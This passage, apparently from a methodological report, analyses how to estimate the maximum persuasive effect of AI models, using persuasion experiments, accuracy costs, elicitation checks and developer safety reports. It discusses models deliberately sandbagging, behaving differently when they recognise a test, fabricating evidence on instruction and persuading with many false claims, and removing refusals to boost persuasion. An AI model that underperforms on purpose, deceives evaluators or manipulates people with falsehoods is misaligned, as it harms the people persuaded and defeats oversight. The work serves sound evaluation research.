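The 500 selected conversations had an average effect of 15.9 pp, which is 69% more than the 9.4 pp for all the conditions tested. Among participants who disagreed with the position at the start, the effect was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp under average conditions. That is an increase of 72%. (The published paper gives 74.3%, which fits the 26.5 pp in the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues.)

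A shift of 26 points would move someone from 35 to 61 on the scale, from mild opposition to mild support. In the 2026 experiments, such reversals were common even with the information prompt alone. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader.

Five hundred conversations is only about as many as three combinations contain, and most of the 500 probably used the information prompt. The selected conversations averaged 22.5 fact-checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. In the third study, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt averaged a similar 22.3 claims, 28% of which were inaccurate.

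The choice of model and prompt therefore seems to account for most of the estimated maximum effect. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 15.5 pp and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 15.4 pp. Both figures average over conversations with and without the reward model and personal data. Choosing the best settings for those two methods raised the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

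Simple addition gives nearly the same result. The March 2025 GPT-4o had an average effect of 11.8 pp across all prompts, without the reward model. Adding the gains from the other methods gives

> 11.8 + 3.0 (information prompt) + 1.0 (reward model) + 0.2 (personal data) = 16.0 pp

The information prompt's 3.0 pp is its advantage over the average of the eight prompts. The estimate includes only half of the usual 0.43 pp for personal data because about half of the conversations used to calculate the 11.8 pp already included such data.

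The methods' effects appear to add up, with little sign that they multiply. The second study tested this for SFT and the reward model and found no significant interaction (−0.26 pp, with an interval from −1.11 to 0.60). The main exception is that the information prompt helps some models more than others, which is a good reason to test combinations instead of adding up their separate effects.

### How firm the estimate is

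With 500 people and a standard deviation of 16 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.7 pp. Uncertainty about the control group, which had 1,052 people in the third study, raises this to about 0.9 pp. A rough 95% interval for the ceiling is 14.2 to 17.6 pp. The 26.1 pp estimate is less certain if it comes from the same 500 conversations, because only some of those people disagreed at the start.

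Cross-fitting removes the effect of luck in choosing among the tested combinations, but it doesn't estimate how persuasive untested combinations would be. The tested models date from early 2025, and the team did not apply SFT to the strongest of them. An actor with newer models, better-worded prompts or RL could exceed 15.9 pp even with the same participants and issues.

The 15.9 pp estimate is also for the immediate effect. When the team contacted participants in the first study again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. If the effect of the most persuasive conversations faded at the same rate, it would shrink to about 6 or 7 pp.

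### Comparison with newer models

In the first two experiments of 2026, newer commercial models reached an average of 13.9 pp with the information prompt alone. It is tempting to conclude that the other methods are worth the remaining 2 pp, or that newer models have become less persuasive. The two figures support neither conclusion, because the studies differed in several ways:

- *Issues.* The 2026 experiments used only the ten positions that the debaters had picked, while the 2025 ceiling covers 697.
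- *Length.* Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in 2026 and an average of nine in 2025.
- *Participants.* Many people took part in several conversations in 2026, each on a different issue within an experiment. Their starting opinions may also have left a different amount of room for change.
- *Selection.* The 13.9 pp averages over all the unrestricted AI models in those experiments, while the 15.9 pp covers only the most promising conditions.

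The control groups are not a reason for the difference, since both studies compared persuasion with an AI chat about a non-political subject.

Participants' starting opinions can strongly affect the results. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. A modest change in the mix of participants or issues could therefore produce a gap of 2 pp even if the models stayed the same.

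The newer models also made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with 22.5 in the most persuasive conversations of 2025. That should have made them more persuasive if claims work the same way in both settings, so something else in the 2026 design may have reduced the effect. To measure how much newer models have improved, researchers would need to test them alongside an old model with its old prompt, on the same issues and with people assigned at random. They could then add the reward model and personal data to the newer models to estimate a new maximum.

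### Putting the methods on one scale

Another way to judge a method is by how much larger a model would have to be to gain as much persuasiveness. To estimate how persuasiveness increases with size, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the persuasive effects of 17 models without persuasion training to the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. For the open models, that number is about six per parameter for each token of training text.

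Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in computation (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, the figure was 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25). Differences in developers' training can't distort this second estimate. At the bottom of the range, a model with half a billion parameters moved opinion by 1.2 pp. Llama 3.1 405B, with about 5,000 times as much computation, moved it by 8.7 pp.

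A gain from any other method can then be converted into an equivalent increase in computation:

> equivalent increase = 10^(gain ÷ return to a tenfold increase)

For the information prompt, this is 10^(2.29 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 28. The table gives the results with both estimates of the return.

| Change | Gain | Equivalent increase at 1.59 pp | Equivalent increase at 1.83 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 pp | 1.9× | 1.7× |
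| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp | 2.5× | 2.2× |
| Information prompt instead of plain instruction | 2.29 pp | 28× | 18× |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 29× | 19× |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o | 3.50 pp | 160× | 82× |
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 pp | 180× | 93× |
| Best combinations instead of the average condition | 6.5 pp | 12,000× | 3,600× |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the multiples. The return appears in an exponent, so a small error in it changes the multiples a lot. Across the return's interval of 1.07 to 2.13 pp, the information prompt has the same effect as using between 12 and about 140 times as much computation. The last row also overstates the effect of elicitation alone, because the average condition includes much weaker models and part of the 6.5 pp comes from replacing them.

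A more basic problem is that the return may not hold for the largest models. Among models with their developers' full training, a tenfold increase was associated with only 0.32 pp more persuasion, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. If the true return there is close to zero, no realistic increase in size would match even a modest gain from prompting. Companies also don't disclose how much computation they use for training, so figures for commercial models are outside estimates. The paper lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in one table and about four times that in another.

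The line's prediction of 3.19 pp for a hundredfold increase beyond the leading models extrapolates past anything the team tested. Returns might diminish, and Hackenburg and colleagues point to theories of communication that posit hard limits to how far people can be persuaded. But the comparison suggests that the size of new models alone would be a poor guide to their persuasiveness, because a few sentences of instructions or an undisclosed change in training may matter more than a tenfold increase in computation.

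### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive combinations also spread more false information. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of the model with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated well with the AI's (r = 0.84).

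In an average conversation, the AI made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the 500 most promising ones, it made 22.5, of which 30% were inaccurate:

> average conversation: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims
>
> most promising conversations: 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims

The share of claims that were false nearly doubled, and the number of false claims a participant read rose more than sevenfold. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 5 to 16.

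Most of this change seems to come from the models and the information prompt. The table shows each model's results in the third study with that prompt and with the other seven prompts.

| Model | Effect, other prompts | Effect, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 pp | 10.4 pp | 90% | 84% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 pp | 11.8 pp | 73% | 45% |
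| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 pp | 15.5 pp | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 pp | 15.4 pp | 78% | 62% |

The prompt made every model more persuasive and less accurate. The reward model had made the Llama models slightly less accurate, but it had no clear effect on the accuracy of the commercial models.

However, false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o were equally persuasive, although GPT-4.5 was 10 percentage points more accurate. Grok-3 was by far the least accurate, and it was less persuasive than either. Models may make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they have to produce 20 or 30 in a few minutes.

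In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B that it could fabricate evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. About 1,800 people talked with each version. The model allowed to fabricate was not clearly more persuasive, as the interval for the difference ran from −1.74 to 0.28 pp.

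This was a weak test of lying, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The information prompt produced about nine claims per conversation in that study, so the instruction added roughly a quarter of an inaccurate claim per conversation. The result shows that this instruction didn't help this model persuade people, but a model that fabricated skilfully and often might do better.

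The team also compared conditions and found that inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion in any of the studies after controlling for the total number of claims. In the third study, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 pp more persuasion, but inaccuracy offset 0.30 pp of that, so a false claim added almost nothing. In the 2026 data, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims in that data also had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up".

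The loss of accuracy is a reason to estimate two maximums, one with no limits on honesty and one for an actor who must avoid being caught in errors. If such an actor needed at least 80% of claims to be accurate, the highest effect in the table would fall from 15.5 to 10.5 pp. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because the team did not try to make the models both accurate and persuasive, and a model that could check its facts during the conversation might remain more persuasive. The loss of persuasiveness would also depend on which side the evidence favours, as Costello and colleagues found when they restricted GPT-4o to accurate arguments about conspiracy theories.

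## Checking whether the attempt fell short

The 15.9 pp estimate from the 2025 experiments is a lower bound, and the true maximum could be much higher. *Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. The result alone can't show whether this happened, because a weak persuader and a strong one that was set up badly can have the same effect. Testers have to check the transcripts, the participants' answers and the study design for signs of it.

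### Models that don't try

A small effect may mean that the model argued badly or that it didn't argue at all. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade. In its benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), the tested model talks to a second model playing someone who doubts a statement. Other models then classify each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. The 600 statements cover topics from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts.

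Every model tried to persuade on the harmless statements. On five kinds of serious harm, such as violence and human trafficking, GPT-4o tried in 48% to 91% of cases and refused in 9% to 39%. After further training removed its safeguards, it tried in at least 93% of cases and refused in at most 2%. So if the standard GPT-4o barely changed opinions on one of these subjects, testers should check for refusals before concluding that it can't persuade.

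Refusal rates from other safety tests are a poor substitute for this check. GPT-4o argued for 59 of 100 harmful statements, but refused every request for direct help with the same acts. A model's willingness to persuade also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up from February 2026, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The standard GPT-4o sometimes refused to argue for serious harms, but it promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations in an experiment by Costello and colleagues. Testers should therefore measure attempts on the same issues they use to measure opinion.

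Half-hearted compliance is harder to spot than a refusal. On harmful subjects, the open model Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor argued for the statement, so a search for refusals would miss these replies. Kowal and colleagues also found that attempts became rarer over ten turns, as conversations drifted into side issues or flattery, so testers should check every turn. The 97% figure for GPT-4o on conspiracy theories comes from its first substantive reply in each conversation and doesn't show that the model kept trying to persuade.

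An AI judge can help check whether a model tried to persuade, but only roughly. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time when telling attempts from non-attempts, but only 2% of the time when placing an attempt's strength on a 100-point scale. Claim counts are a better sign of weak effort. In the third study of 2025, GPT-4.5 made about 22 claims per conversation with the information prompt, so a similar model that makes five with that prompt is probably not following it. Claim counts are comparable only if they use the same counting rules. Costello and colleagues counted 35 claims per conversation in their first three experiments, but only about 12 or 13 were checkable and bore on the conspiracy theory.

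Dropping the conversations in which the model refused and averaging the rest would undo the random assignment, because a model may refuse more often on certain issues or with certain people, and the control group would still include people like those who had been dropped. It is safer to fix the problem, which can take some work, and run the test again with new participants. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that its makers had already altered to refuse less, and it still refused the instruction to write more persuasively until they trained it further.

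### Models that hold back

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models selectively underperformed when told to, and others in which some models did so without being told.

Neuropsychologists have a way to detect deliberate underperformance, which they use to check whether patients are faking memory problems. Someone who knows nothing gets about half the answers right on a test with two options per question, so someone who scores far below half must know the right answers and be avoiding them. This method could miss the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness*, which favoured certain answer positions when told to do badly instead of avoiding the right answers. It also doesn't suit persuasion, because a conversation has no right answer and no score that corresponds to guessing.

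*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) tested other methods in a game between two teams. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The other team could question the models, examine their internal workings or train them further, but couldn't reliably identify the underperforming ones. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did.

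Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters little when estimating a ceiling, because testers want the higher score whatever the reason.

What counts as a correct demonstration is less clear in persuasion. The closest equivalent is the supervised fine-tuning in the 2025 experiments, which trained two Llama models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations and added only 0.26 percentage points to their persuasive effect. This is weak evidence that those models had little hidden ability, because the examples could have come from models that were also performing below their ability.

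A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Persuasion experiments could be easy to recognise, since the model is assigned a position and then talks to a stranger for at most ten turns. Testers can remove some of these signs from a random half of the conversations and compare the two halves. If the model makes more claims or moves opinion further when the signs are gone, the original estimate was too low. If nothing changes, the model may still have recognised the test in both halves.

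### Methods tuned to the wrong audience

A team that can't afford enough human participants may use language models as simulated listeners when choosing prompts or training models. The resulting system can be good at persuading language models but mediocre at persuading people.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, then compared their reactions with those of simulated listeners. An AI judge rated how human the reactions seemed on a 100-point scale. Real people scored 80, an ordinary language model playing a listener scored 65, and a simulated listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, updated by the rules of probability, scored 81.

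The choice of simulated listener also affected which persuaders seemed effective. The ordinary listener moved 7.6 points towards a deliberately naive persuader, while the one with the belief network didn't move towards it at all. Switching listeners changed the ranking of leading models too. An AI assigned the human-likeness scores, so they don't establish that the belief network is realistic. But these differences show that testers who rely on a single simulator could discard their best method.

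If a gain in persuasiveness in simulation shrinks or disappears with people, the simulated feedback was poor. That result doesn't show how much the same training would achieve with feedback from people. Testers should also take a few methods that did badly in simulation and try them on people, because otherwise they will never find out which effective methods the simulation led them to reject.

### Participants with little room to move

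Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, however good the argument. Suppose half of the participants start at 50 and half at 90. Method A moves everyone up 10 points, and method B moves everyone up 20 points where the scale allows it:

> method A: (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points
>
> method B: (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15 points

Method B is twice as strong but looks only 50% better. Many final answers at the end of the scale are a sign of this problem. It may also partly explain why the AI's lead over human persuaders in 2026 was smaller among people who already agreed, as Hackenburg and colleagues note.

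Choosing issues with moderate public support reduces the problem. Moore and colleagues went further and had the AI argue for a statement if the participant's first answer was 50 or below, and against it otherwise, so everyone had at least half the scale left to move. The control group needs to be assigned sides by the same rule, because people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a less extreme second one even if nobody persuades them.

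The country studied can matter too. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between the UK, the US and India, and warn that results from one region may not hold in another. A ceiling measured on British volunteers could therefore be too low for other populations.

### Samples too small to show a gain

A study can also miss a real improvement because it has too few participants. The calculation for comparing two prompts works for any method. If final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, close to the 16 points in the 2025 experiments, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of *d* points needs

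> people per group = 2 × (2.8 × 15 ÷ d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to reach that threshold, the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors above it.

The table applies the formula to gains that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025.

| Method | Gain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
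| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 pp | 272 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 655 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp | 8,890 |
| Personal data | 0.43 pp | 19,100 |

The number of participants needed rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting a gain about a fifth as large takes 29 times as many people. A study with 655 people per group is a reasonable test of a reward model on open models. If it tested personal data instead, it would miss the true gain of 0.43 pp about 92% of the time. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from −1.6 to 1.6 pp, which includes gains nearly four times as large as the true one.

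A planned sample can still be too small, as in Dalmiere and colleagues' study of preference optimisation. They chose its size to detect an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, based on the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over a human debater without any. But preference optimisation only refined a model that had already learned to persuade, so there was little reason to expect a gain that large. With about 175 people per group, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would have had only about a 29% chance of reaching significance.

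The debaters AISI coached in 2026 are a similar case. After coaching, they made 54% more claims per conversation but were only 1.0 pp more persuasive (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Across the 2026 groups, each doubling of claims was associated with a 2.6 pp increase in persuasion. At that rate, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 pp, which is well inside the interval. The result therefore doesn't show that coaching failed or that the debaters had reached their limit.

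To claim that a method adds nothing important, testers should name the smallest gain that would matter and show that their confidence interval excludes it. If the method truly adds nothing, testers need about 2,800 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 1 percentage point with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

### Looking for a better result

The test may have missed something even if none of these problems appears. Testers can check by including a method already known to work. The information prompt beat the plain instruction by 2.29 percentage points in 2025, so a well-powered test of a similar model should also find an advantage. If it doesn't, the participants, the message length or the model's compliance may be the reason, and the test's other null results are weak evidence. In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, GPT-4 failed to beat a one-sentence neutral text, which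 is a warning sign of this kind.

The known method is also the baseline for judging new ones. A new technique that beats the plain instruction by 2 percentage points hasn't raised the ceiling on persuasiveness if the information prompt produces the same gain.

A second team can then try to beat the first team's result without seeing its prompts. Both teams need the same model, budget, issues and measure of success. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro were large and independent, but they reported the share of people whose opinions changed, which isn't directly comparable with the 15.9 pp figure. If the second team gets a clearly larger effect on new participants, the first team's estimate was too low. Similar results are more reassuring when the teams used different methods, because teams that start from the same published strategies may overlook the same alternatives.

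Testers can also plot the best effect found so far against the effort spent, such as the number of prompts tried. A curve that is still rising means the search stopped too early, but a flat curve is harder to interpret. The eight prompts in the 2025 experiments had average effects with a standard deviation of about 1.2 pp. If other prompts vary as much, the best of 8 will be about 1.7 pp above the average prompt, and the best of 16 about 2.1 pp. Detecting that 0.4 pp difference would take about 22,000 people per group, so in most studies the curve would look flat even if the search was still finding better prompts.

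A flat curve also applies only to the kind of search that produced it. For example, trying more candidate replies with the 2025 reward model couldn't have shown the value of switching strategies, because the model selected only among replies written under the same prompt.

### Do people themselves set the limit?

Some researchers argue that human psychology will make persuasion level off, however good the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the reasons AI's persuasiveness may not keep rising. They cite, among other sources, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), in which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, because they check a message against what they already believe and their reasons to trust the speaker. If he is right, people would eventually resist even better arguments, and no technique could overcome that resistance.

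Some of Moore and colleagues' data fit this view. Among the 84 people whose opinions they tracked, 44 moved by only about 4 points on average after roughly four messages from GPT-5. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. The first group may have been nearly impossible to persuade, or a different approach might have worked on them.

Measured persuasion must have a limit, since the scale has an end. The disagreement is about whether current methods are close to that limit. If they were, combining them should produce less than the sum of their separate gains, because each method would leave less room for the others to add. In the 2025 experiments, the combined gain was roughly equal to that sum, which suggests that the participants were not yet near a shared limit.

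Signs of a plateau have also disappeared when the method changed. In a 2025 study of single written messages, Hackenburg, Tappin and others found diminishing returns from larger models. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations, a curve that could flatten predicted the results no better than a straight line. The plateau may therefore have come from the single-message format.

The 2026 experiments give an even clearer example. Before the main comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 survey workers competed to persuade people, and invited roughly the top tenth to continue. The table shows how persuasive each group was in the later experiments.

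| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 pp |
| Tournament winners | Four rounds of selection | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp |
| AI with the information prompt | None | 13.9 pp |

The AI moved participants by 13.9 pp on the same ten issues that human persuaders had discussed with similar participants. From the human results alone, one might have concluded that a text conversation can't move people much more than 10 pp on these issues. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did about as well as the coached debaters, so the apparent limit had more to do with how fast people can write than with how far others can be persuaded.

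Evidence for a psychological limit would require an experiment in which several very different methods level off at about the same effect and add little when combined. The participants would need room to move further, and the groups would need to be large enough to reveal small gains. No published experiment appears to have found this pattern. Even if one did, the limit might apply only to a single conversation with a stranger, and a persuader that talked to the same person for months could have a different limit.

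## Reporting a ceiling beside typical performance

A report that gives a ceiling must also state how hard the testers searched for it and what they may have missed, because most readers did not see the search. A regulator might compare the figure with a threshold, and a journalist might want a single number for a headline. Both can make serious mistakes if they don't know the conditions under which the number was obtained.

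### One dataset, several headlines

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support three quite different headlines:

- *Effort makes AI 69% more persuasive.*
- *AI can move opinion by 15.9 percentage points.*
- *AI can move people who disagree by 26.1 percentage points.*

The 69% is a relative increase (15.9 ÷ 9.4 ≈ 1.69), so it doesn't show how large the effect is. Raising an effect from 1.0 to 1.7 pp would produce nearly the same percentage. The 15.9 pp figure shows the size, but not that the average condition already achieved 9.4 pp. The 26.1 pp figure covers only people who disagreed at the start and so had more room to move.

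A careless writer could also mix the groups:

> 26.1 ÷ 9.4 ≈ 2.8

Better methods account for a factor of 1.7 in this nearly threefold difference. The other factor of 1.6 comes from switching to people who disagreed, who moved by 15.2 pp even in the average condition. The full difference therefore overstates how much effort increases AI's persuasiveness.

The clearest headline gives both effects for the same people, measured immediately after the conversation: 9.4 percentage points in the average condition and 15.9 with the best combinations. Readers can then work out the difference or the ratio.

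### A worked report

A full report on the 2025 experiments could begin with the typical and elicited results side by side:

| Result | Average condition | Best combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect on those who disagreed at the start | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
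| Effect on all participants a month later (projected) | 3 to 4 pp | 6 to 7 pp |

The last row assumes that both effects fade as fast as GPT-4o's did in the first study. The rest of the report would record the conditions:

| Item | Entry for the 2025 experiments |
|---|---|
| Actor | A group with paid access to commercial models and the money to collect tens of thousands of conversations |
| Methods | Choice of model, eight prompts, SFT on two open models, a reward model choosing among 12 or 20 replies, personal data |
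| Budget | Three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants (some took part more than once) |
| Model versions | 19 models, including GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two dated versions of GPT-4o |
| Safeguards | Commercial models as released, arguing about ordinary political issues |
| Comparison condition | The average over all conditions tested; a plain instruction to persuade achieved 8.3 pp |
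| Population | Paid adult volunteers in the UK |
| Outcome | Agreement on a 0–100 scale, straight after a text conversation of 2 to 10 turns |
| Uncertainty | Roughly 14.2 to 17.6 pp, from people whose answers did not influence the choice of combinations |
| Not tried | RL on the persuading model, selection across prompts, several wordings of each prompt, repeated conversations |
| Margin for later methods | 3.5 pp, which gives a planning figure of 19.4 pp |

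Some of these entries involve judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues did not describe a particular persuader, so the entry for the actor is an inference from their methods. The entry on safeguards limits the result to subjects that the models were willing to argue about, so the result would be a poor guide to how well the same models could recruit for an extremist group.

The population sampled affects the size of the effect more than the ranking of methods. Weighting the sample to match the UK by age, sex and education hardly changed the main results. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which effects among online volunteers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. They conclude that relative findings, such as facts working better than storytelling, will probably hold elsewhere even if the absolute numbers don't.

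Readers can see from the list of untried methods that the estimate is probably too low, and the next team can start with those methods. The list is easy to leave out because it makes the work look incomplete.

The report should keep the margin separate from the confidence interval, because the interval covers sampling error for the combinations tested and the margin is a guess about methods that nobody has tested yet. The 3.5 pp margin in the table is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, the largest gain from post-training in the data. Someone making a cautious decision could add the margin to the top of the interval and plan for 21.1 pp.

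OpenAI released those two versions less than eight months apart, so a margin of this size might not last long. The report should therefore include a date for repeating the test.

A measured ceiling is only a lower bound on how persuasive a model can be made, so it can't show that the model is safely below a threshold unless there is a margin between the two. A very low result after a serious search is still reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the search.

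### How long the effect lasts

An effect of 15.9 percentage points that lasted for years would matter far more than one that disappeared within a week. Most persuasion experiments measure opinion only once after the conversation, so a report needs to say when it was measured and include any follow-up.

In the first of the 2025 studies, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The follow-up to the 2026 experiments came much later. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their three opinion experiments to rate the same issues again in September 2026, after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them did so. Among the conversations they could follow up, the results were:

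| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect after 5 to 10 months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

By the follow-up, the AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points but was still statistically significant. People who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, so different dropout rates probably don't explain the lead. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up, so the follow-up is somewhat weaker evidence.

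Together, the two follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose an effect kept 39% of its size every month. After ten months, the typical gap in the 2026 follow-up, the remaining share would be

> 0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

or less than a hundredth of one percent. In fact about 14% remained, and even the bottom of the interval (0.4 pp) is about 3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. But it is a good reason not to estimate the effect after a year by assuming that it keeps shrinking at the rate seen in the first month.

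Nobody has measured how long the effect of the most persuasive combinations lasts. If both the ceiling and the typical effect fell to the same 14 or 15% of their initial size after ten months, the ceiling would drop from 15.9 to about 2.3 pp, the typical effect from 9.4 to about 1.4 pp, and the elicitation gap from 6.5 to about 1 pp.

Better methods might also fade at different rates. People might remember a striking story for longer than a list of 20 statistics, for example, even if the statistics moved them further at the time. Testing this would take very large samples. Detecting the information prompt's immediate advantage of 2.29 pp takes about 670 people per group, if opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points. If all effects fade equally, the numbers needed later are

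> after one month (39% left): 670 ÷ 0.39² ≈ 4,400 people per group
>
> after ten months (14% left): 670 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 34,000 people per group

and these are people who return for the follow-up, so the original groups would have to be larger still. A realistic report would follow up the best combination and one comparison condition, not every method.

How long an effect needs to last depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs an effect that lasts one day. A donation or signature remains after the person's enthusiasm has faded. When participants in the 2026 donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the AI's effect on what they gave was no longer detectable, but the charity still had the first donations. Changing how people think about an issue for years would require a lasting effect or repeated conversations.

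### What developers publish

Companies that build advanced models also report on persuasion, usually as one of several dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) added a formal threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add to the risk of severe harm. The definition doesn't include a number. The company also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to prompt a closer look before a model becomes that capable.

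Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) apply this framework to particular models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) takes a different approach.

| Model | Whom it tried to influence | How testers prepared it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 421 people; another 189 read flashcards | Instructions to persuade, with manipulative tactics it could choose to use | More effective than flashcards on most measures |
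| Gemini 3.1 Pro | People | Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer | At most 3.6 times the odds of changing a belief, compared with no AI |
| Grok 4.20 | Another AI model | Tested before xAI applied safeguards | Won 8% of games |

None of the three documents describes fine-tuning a model to persuade, using a reward model to choose its messages, or training it not to refuse requests. None states an upper bound on persuasiveness either. Google DeepMind concludes that its two models stayed below the alert threshold, and xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

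The Gemini 3 Pro test did use people, but its groups were fairly small. If about half of each group changed their minds, the difference between the AI and the flashcards would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The report found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

The 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is difficult to interpret without knowing how many people changed their minds in the comparison group. Odds are the share who changed divided by the share who didn't. Multiplying them by 3.6 has these effects:

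> 10% without AI → 29% with AI
>
> 50% without AI → 78% with AI

The first is an increase of 19 percentage points and the second an increase of 28. Neither can be compared with the 15.9 pp, which is an average shift. The 3.6 is the largest of several results, so it may be partly due to chance. The model card doesn't give the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert, so readers can't tell how close the model came to triggering one.

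Google DeepMind's choice of prompt may have kept the results low. In the company's larger series of experiments, telling the model to use manipulative tactics changed few extra minds on policy, while asking for facts clearly helped in the 2025 experiments. The choice follows from the company's definition of manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues give as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. They treat persuasion with evidence as more benign, but acknowledge that their measure counts every change of opinion, whatever caused it. A model that persuades people with 22 claims, 30% of them wrong, is hard to classify as either manipulation or persuasion with evidence.

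Safeguards may also keep a measured effect below the ceiling. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the AI was least effective on health topics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's medical safeguards held it back there. If so, someone who removed them might get a larger effect.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for conservative evaluations because outsiders "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into assessing risk. The Gemini 3 Pro report mentions a safety margin for the limits of its tests but doesn't give its size. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card describes the company's "safety buffer" as mainly covering new models that appear before the next round of testing, so better ways of using the current model would need a separate margin.

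The company's more recent *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on elicitation. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also has a section on whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. Sections like these would be useful in any report on persuasion.

xAI's test was a game called MakeMeSay. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI calls the benchmark particularly simple and takes the low score as a sign that the model isn't dangerous.

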